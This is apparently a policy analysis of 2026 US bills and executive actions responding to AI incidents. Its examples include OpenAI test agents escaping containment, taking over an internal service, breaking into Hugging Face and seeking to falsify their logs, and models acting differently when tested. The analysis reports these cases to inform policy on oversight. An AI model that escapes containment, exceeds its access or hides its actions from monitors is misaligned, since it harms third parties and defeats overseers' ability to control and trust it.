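The attack did give the sponsors a powerful argument. In a joint release from Representative Lori Trahan's office, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited that week's escape as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". *Congress moves at tech pace* noted that seven weeks from discussion draft to bill is fast for Congress. The bill was ready when the incident made it newsworthy, much as a drug bill was already pending when the elixir deaths occurred in 1937.

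The August proposal is the clearest case of the incidents changing a lawmaker's aims. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the six sponsors, wanted to add explicit rules on how developers contain their models. In Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), he said the bill assumed developers would work on containment and encouraged third parties to check that work. But the framework's nine subjects don't mention isolating tests, so a developer could cover all nine without planning how to keep its agents offline. A containment rule would have addressed what went wrong at OpenAI more directly than a reporting rule.

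Subramanyam asked for ideas on how to write such a rule, which is difficult to draft. A requirement to disconnect every test from the internet would be easy to enforce but would block legitimate research on agents that use the web. A requirement to take "reasonable" precautions would be more flexible, but a developer might learn only after an escape that its precautions had fallen short. Congress could instead require that no agent reach a system outside the test without permission, and let the company choose how to prevent it. The TSA switched to this kind of outcome-based rule for pipelines in 2022.

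Obernolte had hoped the committee would consider amendments in September. He told a conference on September 17 that he now hoped for a hearing in November, Saxena reported.

Trahan's revisions of November 19 go furthest. They would extend reporting to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about, let the government order corrective action, and keep state laws stronger than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

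Three of these changes match specific failures at OpenAI. A duty to report near misses would apply whether or not reaching the internet in May, or taking over an internal service in June, amounted to a loss of control. The "should have known" standard would start the 72-hour reporting deadline even if a developer's monitoring was poor or its staff ignored a warning. If a competent team would have recognized the takeover from the June 27 monitoring alert, the report would have been due on June 30, 11 days before the break-in. Developers would object, with some reason, that almost any warning looks obvious after a disaster.

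Corrective orders would give officials an option between receiving a report and declaring an emergency. With that power, an official who learned on July 8 that agents had seized an internal server could have ordered OpenAI to prove its repairs worked before continuing, without having to predict a billion dollars in damage. Of all the changes since June, this one might have done the most to stop the attack, but only if the official had acted within three days.

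Even so, the incidents don't explain the whole November package. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA had asked for voluntary reports of near misses, which gave Trahan a model. The new rules on self-improvement have little to do with agents escaping from tests. Her change on state law came 16 days after Democrats won both houses, when she had less need to compromise with a Republican co-author.

### What would happen to state laws

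Preemption caused the most opposition to the June draft. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the draft's three-year block with a proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. The draft's block was narrower, but it still covered much more than catastrophic risk. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would have displaced a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another on watermarks. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

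The July bill preempts fewer laws but has no expiration date. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. According to the section-by-section summary from Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A court would probably have to decide what "new" means. California could argue that its obligations aren't new because it imposed them before Congress acted, while a developer could argue that the word covers anything beyond the federal rules.

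The clause would also block some of the most useful improvements states could make. New York's new AI office could try to require reports of near misses, but under the July bill a developer could have that rule struck down, even though the bill itself wouldn't require such reports. A state rule on isolating tests might survive, because containment isn't one of the three areas. The June draft would probably have blocked that rule as well.

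ARI criticized the July bill for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee could use the public channel to report an incident, but the bill has nothing like the June draft's ban on retaliation, which offered wronged employees their jobs back and double back pay. California's whistleblower protection would probably remain in force, since the bill preempts only obligations in the three listed areas.

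Trahan's November version would make the federal rules a minimum. California could then widen its definition of an incident without waiting for Congress, and developers would lose much of the uniformity they wanted from a national law. The sponsors had already given states a role in enforcement, and Trahan's office argued in June that several enforcers are safer than one because the system would keep working if the federal government neglected it. The same reasoning supports letting states write stronger rules, especially when the federal office has no budget of its own.

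### A judge's order and the SAFE AI outline

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to persuade a judge to order a developer to halt, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order the halt first and defend the decision later.

Federal law already uses both methods for dangerous workplaces. A federal inspector who finds an imminent danger in a mine can order the miners out immediately. If the danger is in a factory, the Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. Mine inspectors have the stronger power partly because a mine accident can kill many people within minutes. An agent breaking into one server after another can also do serious damage before a court hearing. At Hugging Face, the agents gained wide access in less than a day.

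Courts can also move quickly. In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order the same day, without hearing from the other side. Evidence would be a bigger problem than speed. A judge with no background in AI would need a clear explanation of why a model was dangerous, and the government could provide one only if it already had good information from the developer. A judge's power to halt a test therefore depends on early reporting as much as the Secretary's does.

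The case for a judge is strongest when the government might misuse the power. The Secretary of Commerce works for the president and could threaten a 45-day halt to punish a company or help its rival, with no ordinary court review until a final order. Anthropic has had reason to consider this risk. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recalled that the administration had lifted export controls on two Anthropic models, ending a standoff with the company. But Anthropic develops frontier models and so benefits if a halt is harder to obtain, which means its preference for judges isn't neutral.

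Congress could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary stop a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval for anything longer. Neither approach would have stopped OpenAI in July without an earlier warning, because the government didn't know about the June takeover.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, offered another alternative in November, an outline of a SAFE AI Act. Until they turn the outline into a bill, nobody can test its definitions against the break-in or work out when a report would have been due.

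Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a separate bill, the Secure AI Development Act of 2026, on July 21, the day OpenAI announced its role in the attack. According to an Axios report cited by Lau and colleagues, it would create a framework for testing frontier models before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting safety incidents. A voluntary system would not have required OpenAI to report the June takeover, and pre-deployment tests might not have covered a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

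## Government review before release and power to shut models down

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order that invited AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release but disclaimed any power to compel them. Ten days later, his Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models from customers worldwide. Members of Congress have since proposed mandatory reviews, a legal power to shut models down, and a ban. Most of these measures deal with models that a company sells or is about to release, but the break-in at Hugging Face came out of an internal test.

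### The voluntary framework of June 2

The order gave officials 60 days to set up the classified hacking tests that the NSA's director uses to designate "covered frontier models". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework that lets developers ask whether a model they are still building is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. A power company chosen as a partner, for instance, could use the model to find flaws in its own systems before attackers had a model as good.

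The administration had considered a longer review. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, notes that a May draft allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14. According to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026), the president was due to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed the signing, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures. The final text states that the section does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

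Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, complained the same day that the order "lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the order mattered more than that, writing that classified benchmarks and a review window amount to "significant institutional architecture" even if nobody has to use them (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). Congress could later make the process compulsory without having to build it first.

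There is little public evidence of what the framework has produced since its August 1 deadline. The benchmarks are secret, and the government does not appear to have published a list of covered models or of developers that have offered them. Anthropic promised at the end of June to give government partners more early access for independent evaluations, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic starts to restore Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. But that was a month before the deadline, while Anthropic was trying to get its models back on sale.

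### How Washington took two models offline

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, as Rozenshtein recounted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a license. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, put the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

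The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate export regulation lets Commerce inform a particular company that specific exports need a license. Commerce often sends these "is informed" letters to chip companies about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) called this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world. The letter could apply to foreign nationals inside the United States because U.S. export rules have long treated giving them controlled technology there as an export.

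The letter's legality is still unsettled. One question, raised in an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, is whether a provider has "exported" anything when a foreign customer sends a prompt and receives a reply, since the model stays on the provider's computers. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reported that Commerce had stretched laws about transferring technology to cover merely using it. The controls ended after 18 days, apparently before any court had ruled on them.

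Commerce's letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said officials were worried about reported ways of "jailbreaking" the models, or getting around their safeguards against misuse. It considered the flaws minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security noted that the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, which led some people to suspect that the government was singling the company out. That suspicion is unproven, but Commerce had no good way to answer it because its letter gave no reasons. On June 18, House members asked Commerce to identify its legal authority, its method of evaluating models and its plans for similar actions, in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026).

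The two sides settled the dispute by negotiation. In late June, Commerce let some American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" (Fortune, 2026). He lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively, according to DW. Anthropic also added a filter that it says blocks, more than 99 percent of the time, the jailbreaking technique described in an Amazon report, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, but Mythos 5 returned only for selected U.S. organizations.

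The June 2 order did not prevent any of this. Its clause against licensing limits only the section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. A company that read the order as a promise not to require licenses was therefore mistaken.

The suspension was also poorly suited to the kind of incident that became public in July. The government worried that people would misuse Anthropic's models, whereas Mythos 5 uploaded its malicious software package on its own during a test. The June letter would have let American employees keep running such tests. If OpenAI had received the same letter in early July, it would have had to change who could work on the ExploitGym test, but its agents could have escaped just as easily.

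### Mandatory review by the NSA

Gottheimer announced a mandatory alternative, the American AI Security Act, on September 18, 60 days after OpenAI traced the break-in to its agents. He introduced it on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described these as the most powerful models. The Act's effect would depend heavily on which models Commerce chose to cover, and developers would presumably lobby hard over that choice.

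Before releasing a covered model, or deploying one it had substantially modified, a developer would have to give the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

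The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. That makes the review much closer to a license than to advice, because the NSA could recommend changes that took months or made the product less useful. But if the government didn't finish its review in time, the developer could deploy the model. The 1938 drug law had a similar default, which Congress replaced in 1962.

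Release by default protects developers from an agency that is slow or deliberately stalling, but an understaffed agency would let models through without having found them safe. The risk is greatest when several companies submit models at once. Congress could reduce this risk by letting the NSA ask a judge for more time when it has found a specific danger and is still investigating it.

Gottheimer called for mandatory sharing before the break-ins became public, arguing in a June 2 statement that developers must show dangerous models to the government and to relevant operators of critical infrastructure. The incidents may have helped him find a Republican co-sponsor and draw attention to the idea.

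The bill would probably not have required a review of OpenAI's research model, which had no release date. Before OpenAI first sold GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test, the NSA might have examined it and learned how well it could hack. But the agency would have had no obvious reason to ask how OpenAI isolated its own tests. Commerce could try to define "deployment" to include a company's internal use, but MeriTalk describes the bill's purpose as assessing models before they reach users.

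### Senator Warner's alternative

Senator Mark Warner's July 2026 policy framework proposes a SAFE AI Act, separate from the House outline of the same name by Jacobs, Beyer and Maloy. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) summarizes Warner's proposal as a NIST-led process to test and verify AI models, combined with a ban on software meant to bypass their safety controls. The proposal overlaps with the testing bill Warner introduced on July 21.

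The choice between the NSA and NIST would affect how open the testing is. The NSA keeps its methods and results secret, which makes sense for a test of whether a model can attack military networks. NIST normally publishes its methods and invites criticism, so outsiders could check whether its tests were sound, and a small developer could run them before submitting a model. But developers would find it easier to train a model to pass a published test. The two agencies could divide the work, with NIST testing for general reliability and the NSA for the most dangerous capabilities.

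Warner's ban on bypass software would address the jailbreaking behind the June suspension more directly than a review would, but it could hurt people who find such flaws to report them. Amazon's report gave Anthropic the information it needed to build its new filter, so any ban would need a clear exception for good-faith research.

Neither part of the proposal clearly covers a developer's internal tests. Under the proposal, as under Gottheimer's bill, the government would have learned more about GPT-5.6 Sol's capabilities than about how OpenAI was using the model.

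### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. They said it addressed both the Hugging Face break-in and the June suspension, in which Commerce had "to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The June suspension is more likely to have inspired the bill, because Lieu's draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

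The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to companies that offer AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. A system counts if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. The Homeland Security secretary, acting through CISA's director, would write the detailed rules within 90 days. CISA could also require milder steps for lesser dangers, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving users to an earlier version.

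The secretary could order any of these steps after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- a model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
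- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second kind requires any harm, and its thresholds are far lower than those for an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. But the secretary would have to find that an incident had already happened, whereas the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders are for imminent catastrophes. The company would have to obey while it appealed. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Disobeying could cost $20 million a day. Surprisingly, the bill sets no expiry date for an order, though the FRONTIER Act limits a provisional order to 45 days.

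The sponsors' claim that the bill addresses the Hugging Face attack is doubtful because the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because researchers often provoke a model into hiding its actions or resisting shutdown, and they shouldn't have to report every success. But ExploitGym was a structured test, so the exclusion may cover the attack. The government could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of a test, particularly since the bill says red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment. Congress could settle this by limiting the exclusion to conduct within that environment.

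The events of May are easier to fit into the bill because they began while OpenAI was training agents. The agents got around a block on internet access, which resembles the bill's example of a model altering safety restrictions without permission. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were pursuing the goals it had given them by means it hadn't intended. If the events counted, the bill's 15-day reporting deadline would have passed around June 10, a month before the break-in. The deadline for the attack itself would have been August 4. But as with CIRCIA, the reporting duty would start only once an agency had written a rule.

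A kill switch wouldn't have helped OpenAI during the break-in. The company could already stop its agents at any time, as it did with other runs, but it didn't know that it needed to. A switch would matter more if an agent copied a model's weights to outside computers, but then the developer's own switch might not work. A switch also can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For a company like OpenAI, the bill's incident reports and CISA's power to demand records and inspect a site are more valuable than the switch.

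### A ban on superintelligence

The most restrictive proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. According to Crowell & Moring, the bill would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until Congress had set up a federal agency to protect the public. The criteria for superintelligence include whether an AI system can speed up AI research, get into secured systems without authorization, and keep operating when a person tries to shut it down.

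OpenAI's agents showed the second ability in July, and developers already use AI in their research. The ban might cover models already on the market if meeting one or two criteria were enough, but it might cover nothing yet if a model had to meet them all. The pause on development is broader and is the only measure here that might have prevented the July test. It would also stop research unrelated to hacking, and perhaps some research on making models safer.

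### What each proposal says about internal use

The table assumes that each measure had been fully in force since the spring of 2026.

| Measure | What triggers it | Does it cover internal use? | What it would have required of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | A developer offers access to a model | Only if the developer asks for an assessment | Nothing |
| Export-control letter | Commerce decides that access needs a license | Restricts foreign employees, leaves tests alone | Nothing, unless Commerce had sent one |
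| American AI Security Act | Planned release or a substantial modification | Apparently not | Review of GPT-5.6 Sol before release, probably nothing for the research model |
| Warner's testing proposal | NIST-led testing | Apparently not | Similar to the American AI Security Act |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident | Yes, but not structured testing | Possibly a report by about June 10 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced development or release | Yes | Possibly to stop the work altogether |

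Legislators have a practical reason to focus on release, since it happens on a particular day and an official can examine the finished model beforehand. A model in training changes constantly, and its developer may run thousands of tests on it, so a 30-day wait before each test would be unworkable. Internal risks require continuous monitoring, which the FRONTIER Act would assign to licensed verifiers. Congress could still require a single review before a developer first lets a very capable model act as an agent inside the company, when its safeguards are often weakest.

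### Whether reviewers could do the job

Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. The NSA has staff with security clearances who know how hackers work, but it would need help with biology and chemistry, since much of the government's expertise in those fields is outside the agency. NIST would presumably assign Warner's tests to its small AI center.

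CISA is larger, but it mostly defends networks, and the Kill Switch Act would give it an unfamiliar job. MeriTalk reported that Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency on November 12, some $77 million more than the year before. That included over $60 million to hire people for critical positions. To order a shutdown, CISA would need people who could read AI agents' transcripts and decide quickly whether a developer had lost control.

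Even a well-staffed reviewer might measure the wrong thing. Officials can test whether a model can break into a server by asking it to try. Testing whether it would do so unasked is harder, and the more alarming discovery of the summer was that models would. Models may also act differently when they recognize a test, as Anthropic's reconstruction of the Mythos 5 incident suggested, so a reviewer couldn't be sure how they would act on the real internet.

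Reviews can also cause incidents, as the British government's test of Mythos 5 showed. A law that sent every powerful model to a government laboratory should therefore hold that laboratory to the same containment and reporting rules as the developer.

### Delay and competition with China

A review of 30 or 60 days is short compared with a drug trial, but an AI model can lose its lead within months. The delay would be hardest on a small company that needed revenue from its next model to pay for computing power. Gottheimer answers that his bill is about deploying AI safely so that the country can "win the race the right way". His companion bill would keep Chinese models off federal government devices, but Chinese developers could still sell to everyone else while an American rival waited for the NSA to finish its review.

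Delaying a model's release for government review might matter less to the race than it seems, because the developer could still use the model internally to write code or build the next model. This makes the review less burdensome for developers, but it also means the review does little about the risks of internal use.

Delay can also keep less safe models in use. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in the reconstructed incident, and a 60-day wait for a safer replacement would leave customers with the older model. An exemption for urgent safety fixes would help, if developers couldn't claim it for every new product.

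The June suspension may have helped foreign competitors more than a predictable review would. Customers abroad learned that Washington could cut off an American model within hours. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors limited regulation, argued that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as shipments of equipment with serial numbers. The government can stop a company from serving a model, but it can't easily tell which users are foreign.

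### The danger of political misuse

Opponents of licensing worry that an administration could block a critic's model and approve an ally's. The June suspension gave them a plausible example, since Commerce gave no reason for acting against a company that was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. A mandatory NSA review could be open to similar abuse because much of its evidence would be classified. A company might not be allowed to see the finding that kept its product off the market, and the public wouldn't be. Undue leniency would be even harder to detect because the favored company wouldn't complain.

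But the government used its power in June without any AI licensing law. Just Security suggested that Commerce might have to rely on private, one-off directives unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. A statute could require officials to publish their criteria, give the company written reasons, set an expiration date and let a judge see the classified evidence. These requirements wouldn't guarantee fair treatment, but a company could enforce them in court.

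The companies seem to prefer a predictable process to the present uncertainty. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026) reported in late June that Anthropic and OpenAI both disliked case-by-case decisions and wanted the administration to codify the review described in the June 2 order. When Anthropic suspended its models, it called for a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company can support codifying the review and still resist a binding one, since codifying a voluntary framework would leave it free to decline.

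## Investigation and liability after an incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI chose which outsiders examined the incident and what they could see. Two bills introduced since then would create a federal board to investigate such incidents. Other proposals would make AI companies pay for the damage their agents do, and one could send executives to prison. Liability can conflict with investigation, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason to tell investigators as little as possible.

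### An investigation that depended on consent

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI argued in early September that "no government agency has both the mandate and expertise" to investigate the break-in. In a Guardian article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they pointed out that after a plane crash, government experts arrive with legal authority to compel evidence. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the break-in had done so with OpenAI's consent.

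Several agencies had some of the powers or expertise that an investigation needs. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and the FBI can obtain search warrants, but its job is to investigate crimes rather than explain why a test environment failed. The FTC can demand documents, but only to investigate possible violations of the laws it enforces. NIST's AI center has the expertise to evaluate models but can't compel companies to cooperate.

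OpenAI therefore led the inquiry into itself. It promised a review with external advisors, overseen by its own safety committee, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Advocacy groups wanted someone else to lead the inquiry. A coalition asked for an independent federal investigation supported by auditors, according to MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*. Public Citizen's open letter of July 31, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026), asked Congress to open its own investigation.

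The study by the METR and Redwood researchers dealt mainly with July 7 to July 13 and did not establish when OpenAI learned what its agents were doing, as MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) pointed out. Senator Josh Hawley complained that the researchers could not query the internal research model, which was involved in 95 percent of the attack activity. House members asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by August 24 and received only some of them, a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026). The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright.

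### How the NTSB investigates

Arnold and Llerena want a federal body modeled on the NTSB, which investigated the 2025 midair collision near Washington. The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three can belong to the same party. After a serious accident, an airline must notify the NTSB immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. Investigators can question employees, hire outside experts and subpoena evidence, and they can ask a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

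The NTSB also relies on the industry's knowledge. It usually invites the airline, the manufacturer and the unions to take part under its direction, but keeps out their lawyers and insurers. Critics say this gives companies influence over investigations of their own products. But few outsiders understand a new aircraft as well as its manufacturer does, and the same is probably true of a frontier model. The main difference from OpenAI's arrangement is that the NTSB, not the company, decides what to examine and what to publish.

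The NTSB normally publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days. Its final report, which determines the probable cause, often takes a year or more and usually includes recommendations. The Transportation Department must respond within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it and explain any refusal. But it doesn't have to adopt them, as the long delay over ADS-B In shows.

If similar rules had covered AI, OpenAI would have had to notify investigators on July 20, when it traced the attack to its agents, and keep every relevant transcript and log. Companies can destroy logs much more easily than wreckage, and some of OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to falsify theirs. Investigators might have published a preliminary report around August 20, a few days before OpenAI published its own. If the rules had also covered the June takeover of an internal service, investigators could have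 started work soon after July 5 and might have questioned the decision to restart the tests on July 7.

A plane crash is hard to miss, but OpenAI didn't notice its agents' attack for more than a week, so an AI board would depend on good monitoring and a legal duty to report. It would also need limits, since an open-ended inquiry could expose trade secrets unrelated to the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggested clear triggers, investigations confined to the incident, legal protection for some confidential information, and one lead agency to avoid duplication.

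### What became of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The federal government had a similar body for cyberattacks until January 2025. President Biden's cybersecurity order of May 2021 called for a review board modeled on the NTSB, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Calls for NTSB-Style Investigation of Cybersecurity Incidents*. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, with members from government and the security industry.

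In its best-known report, from April 2024, the board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in that let Chinese hackers read senior U.S. officials' email. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. The board had no regulatory power, but it embarrassed Microsoft into making changes, including tying part of its senior executives' pay to security.

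The Cyber Safety Review Board couldn't subpoena anyone, and its private-sector members kept their jobs, so some worked for competitors or customers of the companies it might investigate. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) records a January 2024 hearing on the board's future, but Congress never made the board permanent by law. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed its members while they were reviewing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against telephone companies. ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports that four Democratic senators later asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the board back.

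In July 2026 this board could have asked OpenAI to cooperate but could not have forced it to. The Microsoft report suggests that the board might still have produced a more critical account than researchers who needed the company's permission.

### Two bills for a permanent board

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act after the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. On November 18, Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. The table's details on Markey's bill come from ExecutiveGov and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*, and those on the House bill come from Infosecurity Magazine. A dash marks a point the published accounts don't settle.

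| | Markey's bill | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Independent federal body | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five | — |
| Appointment | By the president, with Senate confirmation | — |
| Subpoena power | Yes | —; the bill sets rules on access to information |
| What it would investigate | Major cyber incidents involving federal civilian systems and other systems, particularly critical infrastructure | Significant cyber incidents affecting U.S. organizations, if a majority of members agree |
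| Near misses | Board examines them and runs a voluntary, anonymized reporting system | — |
| Publication | Public findings and recommendations | —; regular oversight by Congress |
| Power to regulate or punish | None | None; reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability |

Subpoena power would have made the biggest difference after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI excluded the events of May from the METR and Redwood study, but Markey's board could have demanded records of those events and testimony from the staff who let the test continue after the June 27 alert.

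Its independence would also help. Congress removed the NTSB from the Transportation Department in the 1970s because investigators may need to criticize the department. A board inside CISA might have to examine whether CISA's own advice had failed. If Congress also passed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let CISA's director order shutdowns, the board could have to review a decision by the head of its own agency.

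A board in CISA could use the agency's existing offices, security clearances and contacts with companies that suffer attacks. A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would help CISA recruit AI specialists from industry and universities. Markey's board would have to wait for the president to nominate members and the Senate to confirm them. Confirmation doesn't guarantee independence, as President Trump showed in 2025 when he removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown.

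Either board might not have taken the Hugging Face case. Markey's bill gives priority to critical infrastructure. Hugging Face doesn't run power plants or hospitals, but the federal government counts information technology as a critical sector, and developers around the world download software from the company. The case fits the ROOT CAUSE Act's wording more easily, although a majority of the board's members would have to vote to investigate. Either investigation would have begun after the attack, probably once OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

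Investigators could have come in sooner only if someone had reported the earlier near misses. Aviation has had a system for such reports since 1976, two years after a TWA jet hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. A United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain weeks before the crash, but no warning reached TWA's pilots. Pilots can now report their mistakes to NASA, which removes identifying details. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days.

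Markey's voluntary system would give an AI company less reason to report, unless it came with similar leniency. Anonymity would also be hard to preserve because so few companies train frontier models. In June, a description of hundreds of agents sharing a message board might have let a competitor guess that they were OpenAI's.

The incidents seem to have influenced Markey's bill more than the ROOT CAUSE Act. Luttrell presented his bill as a response to cyberwarfare, and the headline of *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked it to a series of technology outages. Both bills also revive an idea from President Biden's 2021 order.

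### How findings become standards

The NTSB addresses many of its recommendations to the FAA, which can turn them into binding rules. An AI board would have no such regulator. It could ask NIST to revise its guidance, ask Congress to change the law, or publicly urge companies to act. But the Under Secretary that the FRONTIER Act would create could write a recommendation into the minimum requirements for safety frameworks.

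If a board concluded that replaying the June takeover before July 7 would have exposed a weakness the agents later used, that would be evidence that skipping a replay had contributed to a break-in. The October practices already recommend such replays, but with this evidence NIST could make the advice more specific, and legislators would have a stronger case for requiring replays.

A board could also compare companies' records. Anthropic, Meta and Google each have access mainly to their own records of the tests involving the contractor Irregular. An investigator who could subpoena all four companies could find out whether Irregular's mistakes explained most of those incidents. If they did, Congress might need a rule for contractors that run tests more than a new licensing system for models.

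Investigation takes time, which can frustrate politicians who want to act while the public is paying attention. But it can prevent a poor rule, such as one based on the explanation Anthropic first gave for its incidents and later withdrew.

### Who pays under existing law

No federal statute deals specifically with harm caused by AI agents, but companies can't escape responsibility by blaming the software. The law generally treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). But it is difficult to prove that the company did something wrong.

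The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorization. A victim can sue if it has lost at least $5,000, and Hugging Face probably lost far more. But OpenAI didn't know that its agents were on Hugging Face's servers, so it is hard to argue that the company intended to access them. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that existing law is difficult to apply when no person intended the hack (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). The act also doesn't let victims sue under it for negligent software design.

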